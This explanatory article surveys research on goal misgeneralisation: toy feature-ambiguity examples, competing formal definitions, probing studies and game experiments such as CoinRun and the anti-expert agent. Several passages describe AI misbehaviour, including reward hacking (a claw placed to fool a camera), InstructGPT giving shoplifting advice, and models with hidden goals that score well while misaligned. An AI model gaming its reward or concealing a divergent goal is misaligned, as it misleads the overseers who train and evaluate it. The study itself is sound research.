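# Which features a trained model generalises along: natural abstractions and goal misgeneralisation

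## What does it mean for a model to generalise along a feature?

To build a machine learning model, developers collect examples of a task, such as recognising a tumour or steering a character through a maze, and choose a way to score performance on them. They then run an algorithm that searches for a program with a high score, called the model, rather than writing the rules themselves. The model's usefulness depends mostly on how it generalises, meaning how it handles inputs that were not among the examples.

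Training examples usually fit several rules at once. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) describes an image classifier that labelled skin lesions malignant if the photograph also showed a ruler. When rulers and malignancy always occur together, "look for a ruler" and "look for a tumour" give the same answers, so the model's score doesn't show which rule it has learned. The two rules give different answers when a ruler appears beside a harmless mole. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, summarises the developers' position as "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

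### Training as a search among functions

Most current models are neural networks. A neural network passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic, multiplying by adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Each setting of the weights determines one function from inputs to outputs, and training means finding a good setting.

In supervised learning, every example comes with the right answer. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) illustrates this with mangoes on a market stall. Each mango has a colour between 0 (dark green) and 1 (dark brown) and a softness between 0 (rock hard) and 1 (mushy), and a buyer who has eaten a few knows which of those were good. A classifier is any rule for which combinations of colour and softness count as "good". Its training error is the share of the eaten mangoes it gets wrong, and the learning algorithm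 searches for a classifier with a low training error. For neural networks the standard method is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every weight a little in whichever direction lowers the error.

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a character in a video game, acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward when it does well, rather than being shown the right answers. Training adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The network computes a policy, a function that takes in observations and outputs actions.

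Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. Large language models are trained in several stages. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, list self-supervised pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The stages use quite different data, but each selects a function by how well it scores.

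### Red and round

A feature is a property of the input, such as an object's colour or position, that a model's output can depend on. Suppose an agent moves around a room of objects and earns a reward of 1 for touching the correct object. In every training room, that object is red and round, and the others are neither.

| Stage | Object | Reward | "Go to red" | "Go to round" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
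| Training | red disc | 1 | goes | goes |
| Training | blue square | 0 | stays away | stays away |
| Training | green triangle | 0 | stays away | stays away |
| Test | red square | none given | goes | stays away |
| Test | blue disc | none given | stays away | goes |

Both rules earn every reward available in training, so the reward doesn't favour either one. Adding more training rooms of the same kind wouldn't change this. The rules lead to different behaviour on both test objects.

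Other rules also fit the training data. An agent that goes to things that are both red and round would ignore both test objects, while one that goes to anything red or round would go to both. The number of rules that fit grows very fast with the number of features. If *k* yes-or-no features always occur together in training, the data show only two of the 2ᵏ possible combinations, the one with every feature and the one with none. A rule can treat each of the remaining 2ᵏ − 2 combinations either way, so there are 4 rules with a perfect score for two features, 64 for three, and 16,384 for four.

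Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a close counterpart of this example. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then put it in mazes that held a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time, leaving aside the mazes where it had to cross the red line to get there. It had generalised along colour. A model generalises along a feature, in other words, when its output follows that feature in cases where features that went together in training come apart. (Brown and Young have since extended the design to agents trained on any of twelve coloured shapes.)

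*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) states the general case. A network with weights θ computes a function *f*(θ), which a scoring function evaluates on the training data. Misgeneralisation becomes possible when two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, give functions that both score well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. If training arrives at the wrong setting, the test score may be very bad, even if the scoring contained no mistakes. In the red-and-round room, every reward is correct whether the designers wanted red things or round ones. Shah and colleagues call such feedback underspecified rather than incorrect. When the resulting model competently pursues something the designers did not intend, the failure is called goal misgeneralisation.

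Their test data mostly come from a different source than the training data. This difference between the situations seen in training and those met afterwards is called distribution shift. Classical learning theory helps little here because, as Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, its guarantees assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones. A red square never occurs in the training rooms, so a rule can be flawless by the classical standard and still get red squares wrong. Holding back some of the data for a final check has the same limitation. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) showed that a single training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on such held-out data but behave very differently in deployment.

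### What breaks the tie

Shah and colleagues say that the model's inductive biases and random effects, such as its initial weights, influence whether training yields *f*(θ₁) or *f*(θ₂). An inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to one rule among several that fit its training data equally well.

Some inductive biases rule out certain rules entirely. For example, a network that receives only black-and-white images cannot learn "go to red". But modern networks can express a vast range of rules. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a well-known 2017 experiment in which researchers replaced the labels of a standard image collection with random ones, and ordinary networks fitted them almost perfectly. Networks this flexible can normally express both the red rule and the round one, so which one they learn depends on a preference among the rules they can express. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious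 or Different* (2025) calls this preference a soft inductive bias.

A learner with two weights illustrates this. It gives each object the score *w*₁ × red + *w*₂ × round, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. We train it to score red discs 1 and objects with neither feature 0. Any weights that add up to 1 fit the training data perfectly. Since the two features always occur together in training, every step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount. If both weights start at zero, they both end at ½, so the red square and the blue disc each score ½.

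If redness is encoded as 2 instead of 1, each step moves *w*₁ twice as far as *w*₂, and training ends with *w*₁ = 0.4 and *w*₂ = 0.2. The red square now scores 0.8 and the blue disc 0.2, so the result has shifted towards colour even though the objects and their rewards are the same as before. Random starting weights can have the same effect. With both features back at 1, a learner that starts at *w*₁ = 0.6 and *w*₂ = 0 ends at 0.8 and 0.2, while swapping the starting weights also swaps the final ones.

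Real networks start from random weights, which can strongly affect which feature they generalise along. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a simplified version of the maze. They varied only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the training mazes. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, many agents went for the line and others for the gem, and most in both groups still navigated competently.

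Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain the difference between the groups by the colour channels the agents relied on, rather than by the first group having learned the shape and the second the colour. An image reaches the agent as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue light, and yellow shows up in both the red and green channels. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line through the green channel would head for a green line because it was green. This explanation seems good but incomplete. In a related test on plain black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for a little over half of the variation in its choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Even so, the property an agent picks up may be one that the experimenter did not think to list, such as brightness in the green channel.

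### Present, represented, used

Whether the training data contain a feature, whether the network represents it internally, and whether the output depends on it are three separate questions. Discussions of what a model "has learned" often conflate them.

A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a network encodes an input. Researchers usually use a probing classifier, or probe, to find out whether a network represents a feature. They leave the trained network unchanged, record its internal activity on many inputs, and train a separate model, the probe, to predict the feature from that activity (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). If the probe predicts the feature accurately, the activity contains information about it.

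A feature can predict the label perfectly without the model representing it well. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks on pictures in which each shape always had the same colour, so either property was enough to predict the label. After training, a probe could recover colour almost perfectly from one of these networks, but shape was much harder to recover, and in some layers harder than before training. The study also found that networks can represent features they don't need. When a network learned to classify by one property, properties irrelevant to its task became harder to recover, but a probe could still recover them at well above chance.

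A model can also represent a feature without using it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a tiny hand-built network that takes three whole numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, and has three internal units, which hold *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*. The output copies the second unit and multiplies the other two by zero. A probe on the first unit will recover *i* + *j* without error, but changing that unit cannot affect the output. Barez and colleagues note that in large networks, such information may be left over from earlier stages of processing.

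To show that a network uses some information, we have to intervene, either by changing the input, as the red square and the blue disc do, or by changing the network's internal representations. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a method that removes the information a probe relies on and then checks whether the network's behaviour changes. It found that high probe accuracy is a poor guide to whether the network uses the information. Barez and colleagues point out that the results of this method can mislead, because behaviour may stay the same if the network holds a second copy of the information elsewhere, or may change because the removal damaged something else.

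*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found similar evidence in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, as it judged factual statements "True" or "False" under instructions to deceive. The researchers split the model's internal activity into 16,384 components and ranked them by their alignment with a probe for truth and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 components. Removing components that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing an equal number that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing a random selection flipped 1%. When the researchers ranked the components using half of the statements and tested on the other half, the gap shrank to 12% against 8.5%, so the order of the effects is better established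 than the size of the difference.

The words "feature" and "representation" can both cause confusion here. Tiwari and colleagues call their components "features", as do most researchers who study the insides of networks. For them a feature is a structure in the network's activity that corresponds to some concept, whereas redness in the sense above belongs to the object in the room. The meaning of "representation" is contested. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the philosopher Harding's proposal that a system represents a property only if it uses the information to perform its task. The paper objects that tying representation to particular tasks makes the notion less general and so less useful in explanations. Keeping "feature" and "representation" separate also lets us say that an agent represents roundness perfectly well but goes to red things anyway.

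Two questions remain open about the agent in the room. The first is how much the data, the design of the network, the order of its training and luck each affect whether it learns red, round or one of the many other rules that fit. The second is whether it tends to learn the concepts that humans have in mind or is just as likely to learn something like brightness in the green channel. The natural abstraction hypothesis implies that it should tend towards the human concepts, because it holds that different learners in the same world converge on the same high-level concepts.

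## When does a wrong generalisation count as a wrong goal?

A classifier that relies on rulers and an agent that heads for yellow gems have both generalised along a feature their designers did not intend. Goal misgeneralisation is narrower, since it also requires the model to pursue the wrong thing competently. To decide whether a case qualifies, we must decide when to attribute a goal to a system, and the published definitions use different criteria for this.

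### Clumsiness, bad rewards and inner search

A model can fail in a new situation because it loses its skills or because it uses them to pursue an unintended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play the platform game CoinRun, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they placed the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, still getting past the enemies and obstacles. If it had died or got stuck instead, they would have called this a failure of capability generalisation. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trace this distinction to Paul Christiano, who in 2018 separated "benign" failures, where the agent is incompetent, from "malign" ones, where it competently pursues an unintended objective.

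The distinction matters because the two failures can need different remedies. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider a model that plans using two learned parts, one that predicts the outcome of each action and one that estimates the reward for that outcome. Better predictions make the model more competent, but if its reward estimates are systematically wrong, they also make it more effective at reaching the wrong outcome.

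Specification gaming, or reward hacking, starts with a mistake in the reward. Ngo and colleagues give the example of a policy trained with human feedback to grab a ball with a claw. It instead put the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping, so the human supervisors rewarded it. Langosco and colleagues point out that a model that games its specification scores highly on its training reward, whereas a model with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on that reward in a new situation.

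This check only works if we know how the original reward would apply to the new situation. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues speculate that its fine-tuning included few harmful questions, and that it therefore learned to answer any question informatively. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to prioritise helpfulness, so they might have rewarded this answer too, in which case the feedback was at fault. One InstructGPT author guessed that the ratings for such answers were noisy, and Shah and colleagues leave the case undecided. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that one system can have both faults, because designers can specify the goal imperfectly and the model can then generalise badly as well.

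Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimisation in 2019 for cases where training produces a network that internally searches for good actions according to its own objective. Shah and colleagues describe this as a type of goal misgeneralisation, while Langosco and colleagues treat the two as distinct. Treating them as distinct seems right, because a network can pursue a proxy without any internal search, and a network that does search can have exactly the intended objective. Such a search could still cause harm, for example if a forecasting system made accurate predictions by making them come true.

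### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues base their formal definition on a test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The test builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can describe the same system either mechanically or in terms of beliefs and desires, and that the second description is justified when it helps us predict the system. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path better than a wish to reach the ground does. "It wants to win" is a far simpler description of the network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo than a list of its weights. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when it's too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

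To make this precise, let τ be a trajectory, the record of what a system observes and does during one run. The test compares two probabilities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) × η_dev(d)

The first sum runs over possible reward functions R. Each has a prior weight η_agt(R), which we choose before seeing any behaviour, and p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce τ. The second sum runs over devices d, which are policies that map inputs to actions without reference to a goal. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if it gets low reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories there. We can then rank the candidate goals by p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R), which is proportional to the probability of each R given the behaviour.

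Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, with these results:

| Behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves randomly from unfamiliar starting points | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
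| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Lower numbers in the middle columns mean higher probabilities. If the logarithms are natural, as in Orseau and colleagues' experiments, the gap between 14.1 and 30 means the misgeneralising behaviour is about eight million times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture. The incompetent behaviour is more probable under the device mixture, and the probability that it came from an agent is only about 7%. The policy that always reaches the goal also counts as an agent, and only its high reward rules it out as a case of goal misgeneralisation.

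A rough calculation explains the large gaps. Picking out one goal among 400 squares adds ln 400 ≈ 6 to the negative log-probability, and most of a direct path to that square then adds little more. The devices in this experiment react only to their last move and the type of square in front of them. Each new reaction adds about ln 4 ≈ 1.4, since there are four possible moves, and a path that turns in one empty square but not in another that looks the same adds more.

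The check is limited because the researchers scripted all four behaviours instead of taking them from trained networks. It shows that the formula sorts clear cases correctly when we already have a suitable list of goals. The result also depends on which devices we allow. Orseau and colleagues note that if a device can be any computer program, some programs will contain a general planner, so the agent description can beat the device description by only a bounded amount. If we instead penalise programs for long computations, almost everything may look like an agent, and we would have to penalise goals to compensate.

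Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful priors over goals are generally hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large, complex environments. For their game-playing agents, they proposed a plausible goal based on the behaviour instead of computing the two mixtures. The definition therefore makes the concept precise, but it can rarely be used to determine whether a real system fits it.

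Langosco and colleagues also state two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. First, the training environment must be diverse enough to produce robust skills, because agents otherwise tend to memorise sequences of actions that fail elsewhere. Second, some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but not in the new environment. Training can easily meet both conditions, because an environment can vary enough to build skills without separating the proxy from the intended goal. For example, CoinRun's training levels had many layouts, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues think most real-world problems meet both conditions, so whether the failure occurs depends mostly on the learner's inductive biases.

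### A task the model could have done

Shah and colleagues give a broader definition, which applies to any learning system and needs no probabilities. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if, in the new setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. Behaviour is consistent with a goal if we can view it as performing the corresponding task well. The model doesn't need an internal representation of the goal or any desire to achieve it.

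By this standard, even an image classifier can have a goal. Shah and colleagues describe the skin-lesion classifier from the previous section as having the goal of detecting rulers. The definition therefore covers shortcuts in supervised learning, but "goal" then means little more than "task that the model performs well".

Shah and colleagues require that the model be capable of the intended task, which excludes some cases that Langosco and colleagues would include. Suppose an agent heads competently for the end of a level because it cannot recognise a coin anywhere else. It gets low reward and looks like an agent, which is enough for Langosco and colleagues' definition. For Shah and colleagues, the answer depends on whether we could tune the agent to collect coins elsewhere with much less training than it would take to learn the task from scratch. If we couldn't, the failure is one of capability.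 They call this account of capability provisional, and it does not specify how much less training the tuning must take.

### Optimal for the wrong objective

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training AI systems to report honestly what they know, defines goal misgeneralisation using optimality in place of both "looks like an agent" and "performs well". An agent's goal misgeneralises when its policy is optimal for the training objective *U* on every training distribution, but its policies on the new distributions are optimal for some other objective *Ũ* and very suboptimal for *U*.

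This version needs no priors and makes proofs possible. For instance, one proof shows that if two sufficiently different objectives have the same optimal policies throughout training, a method that could return any optimal agent may return one that misgeneralises. But real agents are rarely optimal. The maze agent that went for yellow gems occasionally got stuck in a corner, so it would not strictly qualify. The definition also sets no numerical threshold for "very suboptimal".

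Taken literally, the second condition is also too easy to meet. If *Ũ* assigns the same value to every outcome, every policy is optimal for it, so even an agent that moves at random would count as having a "wrong goal". Friedl and colleagues avoid this in their proof by considering only objectives for which, under at least one distribution shift, every optimal policy does very badly on *U*. A similar restriction would improve the definition.

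We can also fix both the intended goal and the proxy in advance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a game level distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy falls more than an amount *C* short of the best possible result for the intended goal. They study shifts from training, where a small share α of levels are distinguishing, to deployment, where a larger share β are. This covers proxies that occasionally fail during training. Friedl and colleagues' definition excludes such proxies if the agent follows them even when they fail. However, the classification only covers the proxy we specified, and a trained model may have learned a different one.

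### Hard cases

Behaviour often fits several goals. In an example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant learns how to book flights for Alice from two of her past choices. It scores each flight by its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice's true weights for these are −1, −5 and −3, but weights of 1, −5 and 2 explain her choices equally well and lead the assistant to book an expensive night flight. Weights of 0.999, −5 and 2 would also explain this booking. The assistant still meets the definition because its behaviour rules out Alice's goal, but we cannot say exactly which goal it has.

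The goal that best fits a model's behaviour can differ even from one it has learned correctly. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) studied optimal policies on a small grid where reaching any of several squares earned the reward. These policies went to the nearest rewarding squares, so a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares explained their behaviour better than the true reward. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) treats this as a general problem. A mouse that runs towards cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese or relief from hunger, and telling these apart would take further tests. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well behavioural data alone can predict what an agent will do in new environments, even if a model of the world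 guides its actions.

Naming a goal only after seeing the behaviour raises a different problem. MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness by how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than random guessing does. A mouse that can move in two directions and moves towards cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 out of a possible 0.69. But if the goal can refer to the mouse's own actions, any fixed policy gets the maximum score, because we can always say the goal was to do exactly what it did. They suggest considering only goals about outcomes or penalising complicated goals. The priors in Langosco and colleagues' definition can serve the same purpose, while Shah and colleagues ask for a "non-trivial task" and leave the rest to judgement.

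It can be difficult to judge whether a model has learned a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten examples in which it should ask for the values of two unknown variables before evaluating an expression. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" They describe its goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. That fits its behaviour, but Gopher could also have been copying the format of the examples. A proposed goal is more informative if it also predicts behaviour in situations we didn't use to identify it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that this might separate "true" goals from spurious ones, but leave it to future work.

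Some systems may have no stable goal. Orseau and colleagues analysed a trajectory that headed for one balloon, then turned towards another before reaching the first. An agent model that allowed changes of goal gave this trajectory a negative log-probability of 30.3, against 64.5 for devices. Lower values mean a better fit, so the system counted as an agent. When the agent model did not allow changes of goal, its value rose to 92.1 and the system counted as a device. Langosco and colleagues did not allow for changes of goal in their grid experiment, so their test could mistake a competent system that switches goals for an incompetent one. Shah and colleagues avoid this by defining goals relative to a setting, but then a goal in one test setting needn't be evidence about the next. Ngo and colleagues add that a model may learn several goals, some intended and some not, that interact in complex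 ways in new situations.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively and reflects only how well a formal model fits a system. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) also questions whether agents and non-agents can be distinguished in principle. These objections count against the claim that the agent-device test detects some hidden property, but they are weaker against using it to compare predictions, which Orseau and colleagues always presented as relative to an observer.

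A more practical problem is that a model can have a wrong goal without yet behaving badly. Ngo and colleagues therefore use a stricter notion: a model has an internally represented goal if it consistently selects actions by predicting whether they will lead to outcomes it favours. If such a model expects good behaviour to serve its goal, it may earn high reward in every test, and none of the behavioural definitions will apply to it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) responds to this concern by combining behavioural tests with probes that decode an agent's beliefs about its surroundings and its plans several steps ahead, and checking whether its actions are consistent with those beliefs and plans.

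## What have game-playing agents learned in place of the intended goal?

The clearest cases of goal misgeneralisation come from simple games, where researchers know exactly what earns reward, can rearrange the game's layout after training, and can train many agents with little compute. Langosco and colleagues posted the first such experiments in 2021, when they still called the problem "objective robustness failure", and published them in 2022. Shah and colleagues added others the same year.

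| Game | Training | Changed test | What the agent did | Type of proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end | Direction |
| Cheese maze | Cheese in the top-right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner | Location |
| Line maze | Yellow line | Red line and yellow gem | Usually went to the gem | Ambiguous appearance |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest | Instrumental step |
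| Monster Gridworld | Episodes of 25 steps | Episodes of 200 steps | Kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone | Instrumental step |
| Tree Gridworld | Many trees, little skill | Few trees, more skill | Chopped down every tree | Short-term reward |
| Coloured spheres | Partner visits them in the right order | Partner visits them in a wrong order | Followed the partner | Imitation |

Langosco and colleagues ran the experiments with CoinRun, the two mazes, and keys and chests. Shah and colleagues ran the other three.

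### Running right and going to the corner

Langosco and colleagues adapted their games from Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games that generates new levels automatically. Their agents saw only pixels and trained on 100,000 levels, so memorising a route would not have helped. In CoinRun, agents earned points only by reaching the coin, which gave them 10 points and ended the level.

An agent that runs to the end of a level will hit some coins by accident, so both teams tested how completely the agent ignored the coin by comparing its results with those for an invisible coin. Langosco and colleagues found that it missed the visible coin a little less often than the invisible one. Shah and colleagues, who repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds, found almost no difference. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With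 a Little Help From a Mentor*, report evidence that a CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

If so, the best-known example of goal misgeneralisation is a borderline case under Shah and colleagues' definition, because the agent would first have to learn to recognise the coin.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained in mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top-right five-by-five region. They collected 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose at a fork between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in about 71% of them, so it had not replaced the cheese with the corner as its goal. Three distances predicted its choice 82% of the time. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. For a given path length, the agent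 was more likely to choose the cheese when this distance was shorter.

Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network, which holds 128 grids of numbers about halfway through. In 11 of these grids, the high values marked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the contents of those 11 grids with contents from another maze. This changed the agent's preferred move at the fork in 40% of cases if the cheese was elsewhere in the other maze, compared with 11% if it was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 grids often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze.

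This agent therefore learned some of both the intended goal and the proxy. It represented the cheese and used that representation, but the corner also influenced its behaviour. A likely reason for the difference from CoinRun is that the maze agent still had to find the cheese within the five-by-five region during training, while the CoinRun agent never had to look for the coin.

### Two proxies in one agent

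Each of Langosco and colleagues' agents has a policy, or actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The two share the layers that process the image. Training makes a move more likely if it turns out better than the critic's estimate. After training, only the policy affects what the agent does.

To find out what the critic had learned in CoinRun, the researchers showed it 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the estimate highlighted the wall at the end of the level at least as much as the coin.

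When this wall was made permeable, the agent kept running right in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall. This counts against the idea that the policy had learned to head for a tall wall, since the agent should then have stopped there or come back after passing through. In a typical run, though, the critic's estimate peaked just before the agent passed through the wall. The critic had learned something like "being at the wall is good", while the policy had learned something like "run right".

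Each proxy makes sense given what that part was trained to do. The critic had to predict reward, and being next to the wall reliably meant that a reward was close. The policy had to learn which actions were good, and moving right nearly always was. The space behind the wall never appeared in training, so the test shows how both parts extrapolate to a rather strange situation. The critic also doesn't act, so calling its proxy a "goal" is a loose use of the word.

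The difference still matters in practice, because a developer who examined the critic to find out what the agent was pursuing would have got the wrong answer. Langosco and colleagues add that a policy could misgeneralise even if its critic had learned to value the intended goal.

### The line that was often invisible

The cheese maze and CoinRun both test whether an agent pursues an object or a position. Langosco and colleagues designed the line maze to remove position as a cue, by putting the yellow line in a random place in each training maze. The agent chose the yellow gem over the red line in 89% of 102 test mazes, so it seems to prefer colour to shape.

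Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that lines disappeared about half the time, but gems only about 20% of the time, when the game shrank each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before passing it to the agent. The original agent may therefore have gone to the gem in some mazes because it couldn't see the line. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the gem and the line so that both stayed visible, most of their agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The finding holds up, but the figure of 89% may partly reflect how the objects were drawn.

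The preference for colour over shape is not a general rule. Brown and Young found that shape usually had more influence than colour on how their maze agents generalised. Agents trained with the same procedure can also occasionally differ. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line, changing only the random seed, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating very well. A developer who trained ten agents would probably not have seen this behaviour.

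### Keys, shields and trees

In the keys and chests game, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. Keys are scarce in training, so collecting every key is useful. When keys are plentiful, half of them are useless and collecting them only delays the reward, but the agent still collected them all before opening the last chest. The game displays collected keys in the top-right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the displayed keys.

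Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys partly because they offer more frequent feedback than chests. Unlike position in CoinRun, the number of keys never matched the reward perfectly, even in training, so an agent can learn a proxy that predicts reward well but not perfectly.

In Monster Gridworld, an agent on a 14-by-14 grid gains a point for each apple it picks up and loses one whenever a monster catches it. If the agent is carrying a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield, and the agent loses no points. Monsters were nearly always around during the first 25 steps, so agents trained on 25-step episodes learned to collect shields. In 200-step episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, so they picked up fewer apples.

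These agents collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes, but their behaviour lay between the intended goal and a complete preference for shields. The reward gave them enough information to learn the intended goal, since they sometimes ate apples and earned points for it, and never earned a point for picking up a shield. But always preferring shields scored well enough in short episodes that training didn't remove the preference.

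In Tree Gridworld, nobody changed the environment. The agent did so itself by becoming more competent. It earns a point for each tree it chops, on a grid with room for ten trees, and it learns continuously without the game ever restarting. If *n* trees are left, the probability that a new one appears at each step is

*r* = max(10⁻⁶, 0.3 × log(1 + *n*) / log 11)

This is about 29% with nine trees standing, about 9% with one, and one in a million with none. The best strategy is therefore to leave most of the trees standing.

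At first the agent moved randomly and rarely chopped anything, so there were usually ten trees. At this stage, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. It then became good enough to cut down every tree in most copies of the game, and a long period with almost no reward followed. Eventually it learned to chop when there were seven or more trees and to leave them alone when there were six or fewer. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees never grew back.

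Whether this is goal misgeneralisation is debatable. Shah and colleagues describe the agent as having the goal of chopping trees as fast as possible, but it could also be described as not yet having learned how regrowth works, which would make this a failure of capability. The long recovery doesn't show which description is right, because an agent in an empty forest has very little to learn from. The experiment does show that an agent can cause its own distribution shift, and that continued training may correct the problem only after the damage is done.

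### Following a bad guide

The coloured-sphere agent had to move through a three-dimensional world full of obstacles and visit five places in an order that changed every episode. It gained reward for visiting the correct next place and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, an expert bot sometimes accompanied it for part of the episode and visited the places in the right order. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot disappeared. It received no reward for following the bot in itself, although it was also trained to predict where the bot was.

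Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong place next. The agent followed it and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. For comparison, they also turned the agent's view upside down, and the agent got stuck near the top of the map. This failure of capability lowered the score much less, since a stuck agent doesn't keep visiting wrong places.

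The agent's input included its most recent reward, so it had the information it needed to detect the problem. But its partner had never been wrong in training, so training never rewarded the agent for treating a penalty as evidence against the partner, even if it had learned to use penalties when exploring alone.

### Games built to fail

These failures recur across training runs. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour in each of their games across several random seeds. In Monster Gridworld, Shah and colleagues trained ten agents for each episode length, excluded the best and the worst, and averaged the other eight. But an average can hide quite different individual agents, as the line maze shows.

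Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce such failures, so these examples reveal little about how often the failures occur outside the laboratory. Langosco and colleagues also chose their games and tests to separate a goal from a proxy. Two cases are less artificial. The misleading training levels in CoinRun came from the designers of an ordinary benchmark, who put the coin at the right-hand end by default. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) say that they did not design the behaviour with the anti-expert, which arose in earlier work on how agents learn from each other.

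Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents that had trained on ordinary Atari games. They changed the games, usually to make them easier, by overwriting parts of the games' memory. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the height of the ball, and agents learn to use the paddle to work out where the ball is. The agents play worse if the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Maps of the pixels that influence the agents' actions highlight the ball as well as both paddles, so they would not have exposed this shortcut.

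The researchers then compared agents with people on altered versions of 15 games. In 13 of the games, people did better on the altered version than on the original. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15, and the others did worse.

These results show that reliance on unintended features is common, but they are weaker evidence that agents learn the wrong goals. A lower score may just mean that an agent can no longer play competently. The Pong agents seem to locate the ball in the wrong way rather than pursue a different goal. Blüml and colleagues also mention that agents in Kangaroo fight enemies instead of rescuing a child, but the game awards points for punching enemies, so the reward may explain this behaviour.

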